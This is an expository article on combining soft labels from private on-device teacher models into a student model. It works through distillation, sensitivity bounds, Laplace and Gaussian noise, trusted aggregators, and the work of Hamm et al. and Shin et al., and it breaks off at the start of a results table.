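# Combining soft labels from private on-device models: trusted aggregators and differential privacy noise

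## How private models can teach a student through labels

A machine-learning model can learn from another model's answers instead of that model's training data. One party trains a model on private records, runs it on public inputs, and shares only the answers. Somebody else then trains a second model to reproduce those answers. If many parties do this together, the second model draws on all their records, although no record leaves its owner. Phones are the standard case because they hold photographs, typing and health readings that people would rather not upload. Hospitals and banks are in a similar position.

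The answers still depend on the records, so an outsider who studies them may learn something about a particular person. To reduce this risk, designers usually add random noise to the combined answers. They measure the protection with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output.

### Five phones and three classes

Suppose five people use an app that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and each phone trains its own model on its owner's pictures. These five models are the teachers, and each one stays on its owner's phone. The company behind the app wants a single good classifier for all its customers. It has unlabelled photographs from the web or an image generator, which are called the auxiliary data. Each photograph that the company submits to the teachers is one query.

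For each query a teacher returns a soft label, meaning a probability for every class. In the two-class case, *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (2018) treats a soft label as an estimate of how likely the true label is, given the input. A hard label, or vote, is only the class that the teacher ranks first. For one blurry photograph the five phones might return this:

| Teacher | Cat | Dog | Fox | Hard label |
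|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | cat |
| Phone 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat |
| Phone 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | dog |
| Phone 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | cat |
| Phone 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | dog |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 3 cat, 2 dog |

An aggregator collects the five rows, averages them, adds noise and passes on the result. The company repeats this for thousands of photographs and trains a new model, the student, on the photographs and their noisy averages. It releases only the student to customers. The phones send three numbers per photograph and no model parameters, so the averaging works even if an old phone runs a small network and a new phone runs a large one.

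The noise matters because the procedure gives no rigorous privacy guarantee by itself, even though the student never accesses the teacher's data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, which describes the same sequence with a single teacher.

### Why soft labels carry more than hard ones

Training a student on a teacher's outputs goes by the name of knowledge distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave it that name, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a whole ensemble of models into one. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

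$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, which makes the unlikely classes easier to see. At $T=2$, phone 1's label of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 becomes roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to 1 afterwards. For an ensemble, the student's target can be the average of the members' probabilities, as in the table. The training inputs need no labels of their own.

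The extra information in a soft label is the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. A classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. A student trained on both numbers learns something about which things look alike. In the phone example, the votes are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and none for fox, while the soft average also gives fox a probability of 9 per cent. The separate rows show that the two phones voting for dog only slightly favoured it, which neither the votes nor the average shows.

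Hinton and his co-authors measured how much soft labels help a smaller student network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and the smaller one made 146 with ordinary training. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single constant in its output layer. They tuned that constant on the test set, so the figure is slightly inflated. The student learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

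A speech-recognition experiment comes closer to the case of a student with little data. With 3 per cent of the training data, a model that learned from hard labels classified 44.5 per cent of test frames correctly, and one that learned from soft labels classified 57.0 per cent correctly. The same architecture reached 58.9 per cent when trained with hard labels on all the data.

These teachers had advantages that phones lack. The speech teacher had seen all the data, and when Hinton and colleagues averaged ten models for a related test, all ten had trained on the same recordings. A phone's teacher sees only its owner's pictures, perhaps a few hundred, and most of those might show the same dog. The experiments show that soft labels carry a lot of information, but not that labels from many weak teachers with unbalanced data carry as much. They also show why soft labels pose a privacy problem,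 because a label that can teach a student what an unseen digit looks like can also reveal other things about the training data.

### What differential privacy promises

The definition compares two versions of the world that differ in one person's contribution. Call two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they differ in one privacy unit, the thing that the guarantee is meant to hide. A randomised procedure $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

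$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With epsilon at 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so no result can become more than 1.65 times as likely because of one unit's data. Delta is a small allowance for rare outputs that exceed this limit. Designers keep it far below one divided by the number of people, because with a larger delta, a procedure could meet the guarantee and still publish a few people's records in full.

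Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can perform membership inference, which means guessing from the output whether a given record was in the data. Let $P_{FA}$ be the attacker's false alarm rate and $P_{MD}$ the rate at which the attacker misses records that were there. As *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) sets out, the definition requires $e^{\varepsilon}P_{FA}+P_{MD}\ge 1-\delta$. At epsilon 0.5, an attacker who accepts 5 per cent false alarms can therefore catch at most about 8 per cent of the true members, compared with 5 per cent by blind guessing. At epsilon 4 the limit is about 98 per cent, so the guarantee gives very little protection against this attacker, though a real attack may fall well short of that limit.

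Differential privacy limits only the effect of a person's taking part. It still permits a study to find that smoking causes cancer, which tells an insurer something about every smoker, including those who stayed out of the study.

What the guarantee protects depends on the privacy unit, which determines which datasets count as neighbours (*How to DP-fy ML*, 2023). In a collection of emails, using one email as the unit hides whether any single message was included, while using one user as the unit hides everything that user sent. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains that the smaller unit can fail because one person's examples often resemble each other, so the rest can still expose the person when any one is hidden. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends user-level or larger units whenever possible, at least for synthetic data, but warns that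 very large units make the guarantee much harder to achieve.

An epsilon quoted without its unit of privacy is nearly meaningless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it hard for buyers to know what a vendor's guarantee means. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST to help organisations judge such claims.

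When phones are the teachers, noise that hides one training photograph on a phone also hides the phone's entire contents. Nobody has a useful general bound on how much a neural network's answers shift when one training photograph changes, so the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the phone's soft label could change into any other soft label. Replacing everything on the phone could not change the label more than that.

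This no longer holds when the same data is on several phones. A photograph shared within a family may be used to train four teachers, and then one record can change four rows of the table. *LLM-based Privacy Data Augmentation Guided by Knowledge Distillation with a Distribution Tutor* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by deleting duplicates and dividing a medical text collection into disjoint sets, one per teacher. That requires access to the whole collection, which on-device training is designed to prevent.

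### How far one teacher can move the average

To choose the noise, a designer needs the sensitivity, which is the largest change in the released result that one privacy unit can cause. Suppose the result is the average of $M$ soft labels. If one teacher's label changes from $p$ to $q$ and the others stay the same, the old and new averages differ by $(p-q)/M$. The size of this difference depends on the distance measure.

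Adding up absolute changes gives the $L_1$ sensitivity. Since the entries of $p$ and of $q$ are non-negative and each set sums to 1,

$$\sum_i |p_i-q_i| \;\le\; \sum_i p_i+\sum_i q_i \;=\; 2 .$$

The Euclidean, or straight-line, distance gives the $L_2$ sensitivity. Here

$$\|p-q\|_2^2=\|p\|_2^2+\|q\|_2^2-2\,p\cdot q\;\le\;1+1-0\;=\;2 ,$$

because squaring a probability never makes it larger, and the product term cannot be negative. So one teacher can move the average by at most $2/M$ in the sum of absolute changes and at most $\sqrt2/M$ in Euclidean distance. Both limits are reached when a teacher goes from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another. With five phones they are 0.4 and about 0.28.

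These bounds don't depend on the number of classes, so they are the same for three kinds of animal as for fifty thousand possible next words. The temperature doesn't change them either, since the outputs are still probabilities. Song and colleagues use a Euclidean bound of $\sqrt2$ for the sum of their teachers' outputs, and dividing it by the number of teachers, $M$, gives the bound for the average. Logits have no fixed range, so a designer who averaged them instead would have to clip them first to get a bound.

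This calculation treats hard labels the same as soft labels, because a vote is a soft label with all its weight on one class. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023), which studies teachers that vote, likewise finds that changing one record shifts the vector of vote counts by at most two. It assigns the same privacy loss to a soft label computed from the noisy counts as to the winning class alone. Noisy voting came into use when *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) applied it to ensembles of up to 250 teachers.

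The bounds assume that a teacher's label changes but the teacher remains. If the neighbouring dataset instead lacks the teacher's phone, and the aggregator still divides by $M$, the change is at most $1/M$ on either measure. Two designs with the same stated epsilon can therefore have guarantees that differ by up to a factor of two.

### The noise on a single label

The Laplace mechanism adds to each entry an independent random number with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$, where the scale $b$ is the $L_1$ sensitivity $\Delta_1$ divided by $\varepsilon$. Moving the centre of this distribution by a distance $d$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{d/b}$. Over all the entries, these factors multiply to at most $e^{\Delta_1/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$, so the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with $\delta=0$.

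The Gaussian mechanism draws from the normal distribution instead and scales to the $L_2$ sensitivity. The textbook rule, valid for epsilon below 1, sets the standard deviation at

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta_2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

For one averaged label from 100 phones, with epsilon 0.5 and delta 0.00001, the $L_1$ sensitivity is 0.02. The Laplace scale is therefore $0.02/0.5=0.04$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.057. The $L_2$ sensitivity is 0.0141 and the square root in the textbook Gaussian rule is 4.84, so the Gaussian standard deviation is about 0.14. The textbook rule adds more noise than necessary. The exact calibration, which Song and colleagues use instead, lowers the Gaussian standard deviation to about 0.10.

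If the hundred phones average 0.59 for cat and 0.32 for dog, as the original five did, Laplace noise puts dog ahead of cat in roughly one draw out of 400. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 does so in about 8 draws out of 100. Both kinds of noise mostly hide the 0.09 for fox, which only a soft label could carry. With the original five phones, the Laplace scale would be 0.8, larger than the gap between any two of the averages, and the released label would be nearly worthless. The noise scale is inversely proportional to the number of teachers, so the method needs many of them.

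### Many labels

A student needs many labels, and each one the aggregator releases reveals a little more about the same phones. Under the simplest composition rule, the epsilons of the releases add, so $k$ releases at epsilon 0.5 each have a total epsilon of $0.5k$. Keeping the total at 0.5 means giving each release an epsilon of $0.5/k$, which raises the Laplace scale to $0.04k$.

Gaussian noise grows more slowly, with a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt k$. One can treat $k$ averaged labels as one long list of numbers. Changing one teacher may move every label, but Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares, so the whole list moves by at most $\sqrt{k}\cdot\sqrt2/M$.

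For 100 phones at the settings above, with the exact calibration, Laplace noise therefore has the smaller standard deviation for up to three labels, and Gaussian noise has the smaller one from the fourth label on. At 100 labels, the standard deviation is about 1.0 for Gaussian noise and 5.7 for Laplace. *The magic of Gaussian noise*, a post by the blogger Ted, makes the same comparison for simple counts at epsilon 1. For one count, the standard deviation is 1.4 for Laplace noise and 3.7 for Gaussian, but Gaussian noise has the smaller standard deviation once a person can affect eight counts or more.

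Noise of 1.0 or 5.7 makes a value between 0 and 1 useless. At this level of privacy, a hundred phones cannot produce useful soft labels for a hundred queries, and a design that needs millions of labels requires either a vast number of phones or a much larger epsilon.

These comparisons require the Laplace mechanism to have a delta of exactly zero. If a small delta is acceptable, a designer can use a tighter composition rule, under which Laplace noise also grows with $\sqrt k$ and exceeds the Gaussian only by a constant factor. Very small deltas also favour Laplace. Lowering delta from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion raises the textbook Gaussian figure for a single label from 0.14 to 0.19 but leaves the Laplace scale at 0.04. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues argue on such grounds in *Count on Your Elders* that Laplace noise may be preferable in many settings where the field has come to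 use the Gaussian. For long lists of results, such as thousands of labels, theory now favours the Gaussian. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) proves that no other additive noise improves on it in the limit, at the strong privacy settings that practitioners typically use.

Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, meaning that no computation on a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. After the noisy labels are released, the aggregator can set negative entries to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1 without increasing epsilon. The company can also train ten students on the same labels and keep one, and customers can query that student for years at the original epsilon. Epsilon increases only if the teachers are queried again.

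### Where the noise enters

The calculations so far use central noise, where the aggregator receives every teacher's exact soft label and adds noise once, to the average. With distributed noise, each teacher adds a small share of the noise to its own label, and a protocol among the devices lets the aggregator see only the combined result, which contains the full amount of noise. With local noise, each teacher adds enough noise to protect its own data before it sends its label.

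Central noise gives the most accurate labels but requires the most trust. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that this approach assumes the central party will not look at the sensitive data, share it, or be breached by an intruder. Local noise removes that assumption but makes the result much less accurate, because the total contains every participant's noise instead of one draw. Apple's system for estimating the popularity of emojis uses local noise, and its results are useful only for the most popular ones. Distributed noise can approach central accuracy without a trusted party, but the cryptography typically runs several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

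An aggregator may also be honest but curious, following the protocol while reading whatever passes through it, or an intruder may control part of it. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice of defence on which of these threats a deployment has to expect. Under central noise, an aggregator that keeps a copy of the five-phone table has each phone's exact soft label, and the epsilon on the released student does not limit what that aggregator learns.

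## 2007 to early 2016: from averaged parameters to averaged votes

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith built a general method, sample and aggregate, on the fact that one contribution has little influence on an average. They presented it in 2007 and gave the full account in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2011). They assumed a trusted agency that holds everybody's records and answers questions about them. Some answers are very hard to protect because a single record can change them drastically. Their main example is clustering. On some datasets, an algorithm that groups points around two centres may move both centres a long way when one point moves, and noise large enough to hide this would also hide where the centres are.

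Their remedy is for the agency to draw $m$ small random samples of the data, run the same analysis on each, combine the $m$ answers into one and add noise to the result. A given record appears in only a few of the samples, so it can change only a few of the answers. If the answers are numbers and two thirds of them lie in a narrow interval, the median lies there too, whatever the other third are. The analysis can be any computer program, because the privacy argument does not depend on how it works. But the method gives a good answer only when a small sample leads to roughly the same result as the full data.

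### Averaging the parameters

*Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers* (Pathak, Rane and Raj, 2010) uses datasets that separate parties already own as the samples. Each of $K$ parties trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier with one weight per input feature, and the parties publish the average of their weights plus noise. This noisy average is the released model, with no teachers' labels and no student.

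The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move one party's weights. For a party with $n_j$ records, that distance is at most $2/(n_j\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regulariser, a penalty on large weights that training adds to the error. The party with the fewest records has the largest limit, so Pathak and colleagues set the scale of the Laplace noise to $2/(n_{(1)}\varepsilon\lambda)$, where $n_{(1)}$ is the size of the smallest dataset.

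They did not want to trust anyone with the individual classifiers, so in their protocol a curator, whom they call Charlie, handles only encrypted or masked values. The parties and Charlie first find the smallest dataset under shuffled indices, so that nobody learns whose it is. Every party then submits encrypted noise, and the arithmetic cancels all of it except the smallest party's. Each participant ends up with a random-looking share of the noisy average, and only the sum of all the shares gives the classifier. No participant can subtract the noise alone. The protocol assumes that everyone follows the steps, even if they are curious about what they see.

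The noise is larger than the guarantee requires. The proof uses the change in one party's weights, but averaging divides that change by $K$, so with five parties the noise could be five times smaller. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues showed in *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018) that parties can reduce the noise by adding it inside the secure computation, after aggregation.

Even without noise, splitting the data can change the result. Pathak and colleagues proved that the noiseless average lies within $(K-1)/(n_{(1)}\lambda)$ of the weights that central training would produce. This bound is zero for a single party and grows as the number of parties, $K$, rises or the size of the smallest dataset, $n_{(1)}$, falls. They tested the method by dividing 32,561 census records among five parties and predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The error fell fastest with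 rising epsilon when all five held 6,512 records, and more slowly when the smallest party held 4,884 or 3,256. Five parties with thousands of records each resemble hospitals more than phones. The guarantee also protects only single records, not a party's whole dataset. Averaging weights requires every party to train the same kind of model, and some models, such as decision trees, can't be sensibly averaged.

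### Devices vote and a student learns

Hamm, Cao and Belkin set out to remove the restriction to one kind of model. In *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data*, posted in February 2016 and published that June, they averaged the classifiers' decisions instead of their weights. In their setting, many smart devices each hold a little data and a classifier of any type. A trusted aggregator collects the classifiers, runs them all on unlabelled auxiliary data, and uses their answers as labels to train one global classifier. It then adds noise to that classifier's weights and releases it.

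They considered two simpler designs and rejected both. The aggregator could add noise to all the devices' classifiers and publish them, but one device can change its own classifier completely, so the noise would have to be as large as if there were no other devices. The aggregator could also keep the ensemble and answer customers' queries with noisy votes, but the noise per answer would then grow in proportion to the number of queries. A student avoids both problems because the aggregator releases it once and customers can use it indefinitely.

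For two classes, written $+1$ and $-1$, the student is a weight vector $w$ that minimises

$$R(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(v_i\,w\cdot x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 ,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the auxiliary inputs, $v_i$ is the label that the ensemble assigned, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is small when the prediction $w\cdot x_i$ agrees with the label. Hamm and colleagues required a convex, smooth loss whose slope stays between $-1$ and $1$, and inputs of length at most 1. Logistic regression satisfies the conditions on the loss.

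### Why majority labels need so much more noise

The aggregator needs to know how far the student's weights can move when one device's entire dataset changes. Let $R$ and $R'$ be the objectives before and after the change, with minimisers $w$ and $w'$. The gradient of $R$ is zero at $w$. Because of the regulariser, this gradient grows by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from $w$, so at $w'$ its length is at least $\lambda\|w-w'\|$. The gradient of $R'$ is zero at $w'$, so the gradient of $R$ there is the same as the gradient of $R-R'$. Therefore

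$$\|w-w'\|\le\frac1\lambda\,\max_u\|\nabla (R-R')(u)\| .$$

It remains to see how much the labels can change the gradient. Suppose first that the aggregator labels each input by majority vote. With 1,001 devices, it could happen that the other 1,000 split evenly on every auxiliary input. The last device then decides all $N$ labels, and replacing its classifier with the opposite one flips every label. Each flip changes one term of the gradient by

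$$x_i\,[\ell'(w\cdot x_i)+\ell'(-w\cdot x_i)] ,$$

whose length is at most 2. The average of $N$ such terms is also at most 2, so the sensitivity is $2/\lambda$. Adding devices doesn't lower it, and neither does adding auxiliary data.

Hamm and colleagues then replaced the majority label with the fraction of positive votes, $\alpha_i$, and trained the student on the weighted loss

$$\alpha_i\,\ell(w\cdot x_i)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\ell(-w\cdot x_i) .$$

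If the devices are unanimous, this equals the ordinary loss. If they split evenly, the input pulls the student equally towards both classes. One device can change $\alpha_i$ by at most $1/M$, which changes the gradient term by

$$(\alpha_i-\alpha_i')\,x_i\,[\ell'(w\cdot x_i)+\ell'(-w\cdot x_i)] ,$$

with length at most $2/M$. The sensitivity drops to $2/(\lambda M)$. When a count of 501 to 500 becomes 500 to 501, the majority label flips, while the fraction moves only from 0.5005 to 0.4995.

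Each device still casts a hard vote, and the ensemble's soft label is the share of votes each class receives. An average of hard votes is no more sensitive than an average of soft labels, but sensitivity rises when the aggregator rounds that average to a single class before adding noise.

A similar calculation appears in ordinary private training. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, trained a classifier on $N$ private records and added noise to the finished weights, a method called output perturbation. One record can move those weights by up to $2/(N\lambda)$. A whole device has the influence of one record among $M$ when the labels are vote fractions, but it can have the influence of the entire dataset when they are majority votes.

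The noise is a random vector $\eta$ with density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|\eta\|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity. This multidimensional version of Laplace noise gives differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. The guarantee protects all the data on one device, whereas Pathak and colleagues protected one record.

It also avoids the privacy loss that each label would add if noisy labels were released. The labels stay with the aggregator, and noise is added only once, to the student's weights. One device may change every label by $1/M$, but the student's objective averages over the labels, so using ten times as much auxiliary data does not change the sensitivity.

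### What the error bounds cover

Hamm and colleagues compared the noisy student $w_p$ with any fixed classifier $w_0$. With majority labels, the student's expected loss exceeds that of $w_0$ by terms of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/N$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ term stays the same however many devices take part. With soft labels, the student's expected loss is, with high probability, at most that of $w_0$ plus three terms. The privacy term is

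$$\frac{4(c+\lambda)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta_p)}{\lambda M}\right)^2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $c$ measures how fast the slope of the loss can change (one quarter for logistic regression), and $\delta_p$ is the chance that the noise is unusually large. Doubling the number of devices cuts this term to a quarter. Another term falls in proportion to $1/(\lambda N)$ as the auxiliary data grows, and the last is the regulariser's penalty on $w_0$ itself.

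This result is about rates, and its constants are far too large to predict the accuracy of a real system. For the largest intrusion-detection experiment described below, with 123 features, 20,000 devices, 43,000 auxiliary inputs and $\lambda$ at 0.0001, the privacy term alone exceeds 200,000 at epsilon 1 and 95 per cent confidence. By comparison, a student with all its weights at zero has a logistic loss of about 0.69.

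The bound also measures the student against the ensemble's labels instead of the true ones. If the devices are mostly wrong, a student that copies them perfectly still has a small excess loss. Hamm and colleagues warned about this, and an ICML referee for *Learning privately from multiparty data* asked whether a bound in terms of true labels was possible. Pathak and colleagues had compared their average with central training, so their bound includes the error added by splitting the data. The 2016 bound improves with more devices, but this apparent advantage comes partly from leaving that error out.

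### A thousand users with six samples each

The experiments fill that gap by testing against true labels. Hamm and colleagues compared the soft-label student, the majority-vote student and parameter averaging, all with noise that protects a whole party. They also trained one classifier on all the pooled data without privacy, and separate classifiers on each party's own data. Every model was a logistic regression with $\lambda$ at 0.0001. They set aside about a tenth of the training data as auxiliary inputs, distributed the rest at random among the parties, and averaged the private methods' results over 100 runs.

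The task in the first experiment was to classify motion-sensor readings into six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. A thousand simulated users held six samples each, and about a thousand further samples served as auxiliary data. Central training reached an accuracy of about 0.90, compared with about 0.47 for a user who trained alone.

The table shows the accuracies alongside the amount of noise. For more than two classes, Hamm and colleagues derived slightly different sensitivities, which do not depend on the number of classes. The student has 300 weights (50 features for each of six activities), so the average length of the noise vector is 300 times the sensitivity divided by epsilon.

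| Method | Sensitivity | Average noise length at epsilon 10 | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy as epsilon falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | $\sqrt2/\lambda \approx 14{,}000$ | about 420,000 | 0.79 | useless already at epsilon 10 |
| Soft labels | $\sqrt2/(\lambda M) \approx 14$ | about 420 | 0.76 | better than training alone down to epsilon 1 |
| Parameter averaging | $2\sqrt2/(\lambda M) \approx 28$ | about 850 | 0.67 | better than training alone down to epsilon 1 |

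The regulariser keeps the learned weight vector shorter than about 14,000. At epsilon 10, the noise added to the majority-vote student is about thirty times that limit, so nothing the student learned survives. The noise added to the soft-label student has a length of about 420 at epsilon 10 and 4,200 at epsilon 1, which is consistent with the point at which that student stops being useful.

Without noise, majority labels did slightly better than soft ones (0.79 against 0.76), so soft labels helped in this experiment because they needed less noise, not because they taught the student more. Even without noise, both students scored at least 0.11 below central training. Possible causes include classifiers trained on only six samples and a student trained on only about a thousand inputs, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

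With a thousand users, the useful range for soft labels is epsilon 1 to 10, which is not impressive because epsilon 10 is a very weak guarantee. The noise shrinks as the product of $M$ and epsilon grows, so twenty times as many parties should allow an epsilon twenty times smaller for the same noise. The other two experiments tested larger groups of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 parties.

One experiment used KDD-99, a collection of network connections that are either normal or attacks, with 493,000 training and 311,000 test examples. Each party was a simulated gateway with 22 connections. At weak privacy, the private methods performed roughly between central training and a party training alone. As epsilon shrank, they did worse than a party training alone, though with more parties this happened at a smaller epsilon. The soft-label student stayed close to central training down to an epsilon of about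 0.1 and did better than parameter averaging. The other experiment used malicious web addresses. Each party had nine examples, the aggregator had 16,000 auxiliary inputs, and the test data came from the ten days after the training period. The results were similar, but the private methods trailed central training by more, which Hamm and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples per party.

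One referee saw no clear difference from the method of Pathak and colleagues, and the sensitivities partly explain why. For two classes, the same argument gives a sensitivity of $2/(\lambda M)$ for both soft labels and averaged weights, so both need equally large noise and any difference must come from what the models learned. Another referee asked why the majority-vote student on the web-address data seemed to improve as the privacy became stricter. Stronger noise should make the student worse, so the curve for that method is probably unreliable.

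The simulated users were also easier to combine than real ones. The motion data came from several volunteers, but the random split mixed their readings, so each "user" held a sample of everybody's movements, whereas a real phone records one person's. The auxiliary inputs also came from the same source as the private data, and a company that collects them from the web cannot count on that. *Differential Private Stack Generalization with an Application to Diabetes Prediction* (2018) raises a more basic objection to this group of methods, that non-sensitive public data may not exist at all. Hamm and colleagues had already partly addressed this by arguing that unlabelled data is easier to collect than labelled data, and that the aggregator can protect one auxiliary record as well as one party by multiplying the noise by $(N+M-1)/N$. With a thousand parties and a thousand auxiliary inputs, that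 doubles the noise. With 20,000 parties and 43,000 inputs, it adds a little under half.

### The price of putting noise on the weights

The proof works because a strongly convex objective has a single minimum, which moves only a little when the labels change a little. A deep neural network's objective does not have this property, so a small change in the labels may lead training to quite different weights. The devices could use neural networks, but the released student had to be linear, or linear in some fixed transformation of its inputs. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, criticised the strong assumptions about the model and the loss and called the accuracy guarantees weak. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* dropped the convexity condition by adding Laplace noise to the teachers' votes instead of the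 student's weights.

Adding noise to the weights also means that the aggregator can release only the student. The labelled auxiliary data has no noise, so nobody can publish it or train a second student on it without using more of the privacy budget. Choosing $\lambda$ can also use privacy budget. Hamm and colleagues fixed it after preliminary experiments, and if those used private data, the stated epsilon does not account for them. Chaudhuri and colleagues had already counted such tuning toward the privacy budget and given a private procedure for it.

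The largest assumption is that the entity can be trusted. It receives every device's classifier without any noise, and a linear classifier can reveal almost as much as its training data. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the weights of a regularised linear classifier are a weighted sum of its training inputs. A device that trained on one sample would therefore send a vector proportional to that sample's features, and a device with six samples would send a mixture of only six. Pathak and colleagues had hidden the classifiers from their curator, but this required a complicated protocol. Hamm and colleagues gave up that protection, although their method uses only the classifiers' outputs on the auxiliary inputs. The devices could have labelled those inputs themselves and sent only the labels.

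## 2016: phones send soft labels to a trusted third party

Shin, Hwang and Sung (2016), in *Generative Knowledge Transfer for Neural Language Models*, designed a system in which the phones themselves label the inputs. They worked on language models, which predict how a text continues, like the one behind the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. People keep adopting new words, and to keep its model current a company would normally have to collect what its users type. In this design the company learns the words from the phones' predictions instead. The version posted in August 2016 covered a single teacher and mentioned using several only as a possible extension. A later revision added the phones and the trusted third party.

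The model reads text one character at a time. Its alphabet has 30 symbols: the capital letters, the space, the apostrophe, the full stop and a marker for the end of a sentence. After each character, it returns the probability that each symbol comes next. A soft label here has 30 entries, and every character of text is one query.

### The server writes the text and the phones label it

The procedure has four steps.

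1. The company trains a language model on public or in-house text on its main server. This model will be the student.
2. The server sends a copy of the model to every participating phone.
3. Each phone continues training its copy on its owner's private text, which turns the copy into a teacher.
4. The server's model writes text by repeatedly drawing the next character from its own probabilities, and the server sends this text to all the phones. Each phone returns its soft labels to the third party, which averages them and passes the averages to the server. The server's model then trains on the text and the averages.

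Hamm and colleagues released only a finished student model with noisy weights, and their proof does not cover recurrent neural networks like Shin's. Here the server receives every average, so each one counts as a release.

### How a new word reaches the server

Suppose many phone owners write about January, but the word is missing from the server's public text. The server's model may still write the letters JAN, perhaps as the start of JANE. The averaged label gives U a high probability after JAN, and training on it makes the model more likely to write JANU. Some of the next batch of text then contains JANU, and the phones give A a high probability as the next letter. After a few rounds, the model writes the whole word.

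This is why generated text can replace auxiliary data. If the server sent out ordinary public text that never contained "January", no phone would receive JANU as an input, and the server would never get a label for the next letter. The text has to change as the student learns. In Shin and colleagues' example, each phone labels a batch (a "lot") of 5 million characters in each of ten rounds ("cycles"), so it answers 50 million queries.

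They counted not having to gather unlabelled data as an advantage over Hamm's method. This advantage is limited, because the server's model needs a lot of public text before it can write anything sensible.

They also considered letting a phone's model write the text and sending that text to the other phones, but judged that this protects privacy less well. In one of their examples, a trained teacher continued from FREEMAN, a name in its training data, and one continuation began with WIGTON, another name that follows it in the original. This suggests that a phone that wrote the text would broadcast such names to the others.

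### Soft targets make up for artificial text

The first experiments used one teacher, trained on 215 million characters from the *Wall Street Journal*. The measure was bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. Lower is better. Guessing evenly among 30 symbols scores 4.9, and a score of 1.275 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41. The teacher scored 1.101.

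The teacher then generated new text for two smaller students. A student can train on either a hard target, which is the next character in the text, or the teacher's soft label for that position.

| Training text | Target | Characters | Smallest student | Medium student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | hard | 50 million | 1.329 | 1.274 |
| Generated | soft | 50 million | 1.288 | 1.196 |
| Real | hard | 215 million | 1.275 | 1.148 |
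| Generated | soft | 215 million | 1.275 | 1.165 |
| Generated | soft | 250 million | 1.272 | 1.151 |
| Real | soft | 215 million | 1.272 | 1.146 |

With 50 million characters, both students learned more from generated text with soft labels than from real text with hard targets. The soft labels were essential, since the smallest student reached only 1.311 on the validation text after training on 900 million generated characters with hard targets. Generated text contains many odd sentences, and hard targets teach the student to copy them, while soft labels give it the teacher's full prediction at every position, even in odd sentences.

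The medium student still needed about 250 million labelled characters to perform nearly as well as it did when trained on real text. With 10 million, it scored 1.314. Training an accurate student therefore takes far more than 100 queries, and with 100 phones, even 100 queries required too much noise.

### A hundred phones that know the months

For the test with many phones, Shin and colleagues removed every sentence naming a month, weekday or season from the newspaper text and used these sentences, about 29 million characters, as the private data. The remaining 181 million characters were the server's public data. The text is all in capitals, so the filter for MAY probably also caught the verb, which could help explain why sentences containing any of these 23 names made up 14 per cent of the corpus.

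They split the private text into 100 parts of about 300,000 characters, one per simulated phone, and ran the procedure with 10, 50 and 100 phones. The table gives bits per character on test sentences that contain the private words, on test sentences that don't, and on both together.

| Model | With private words | Without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
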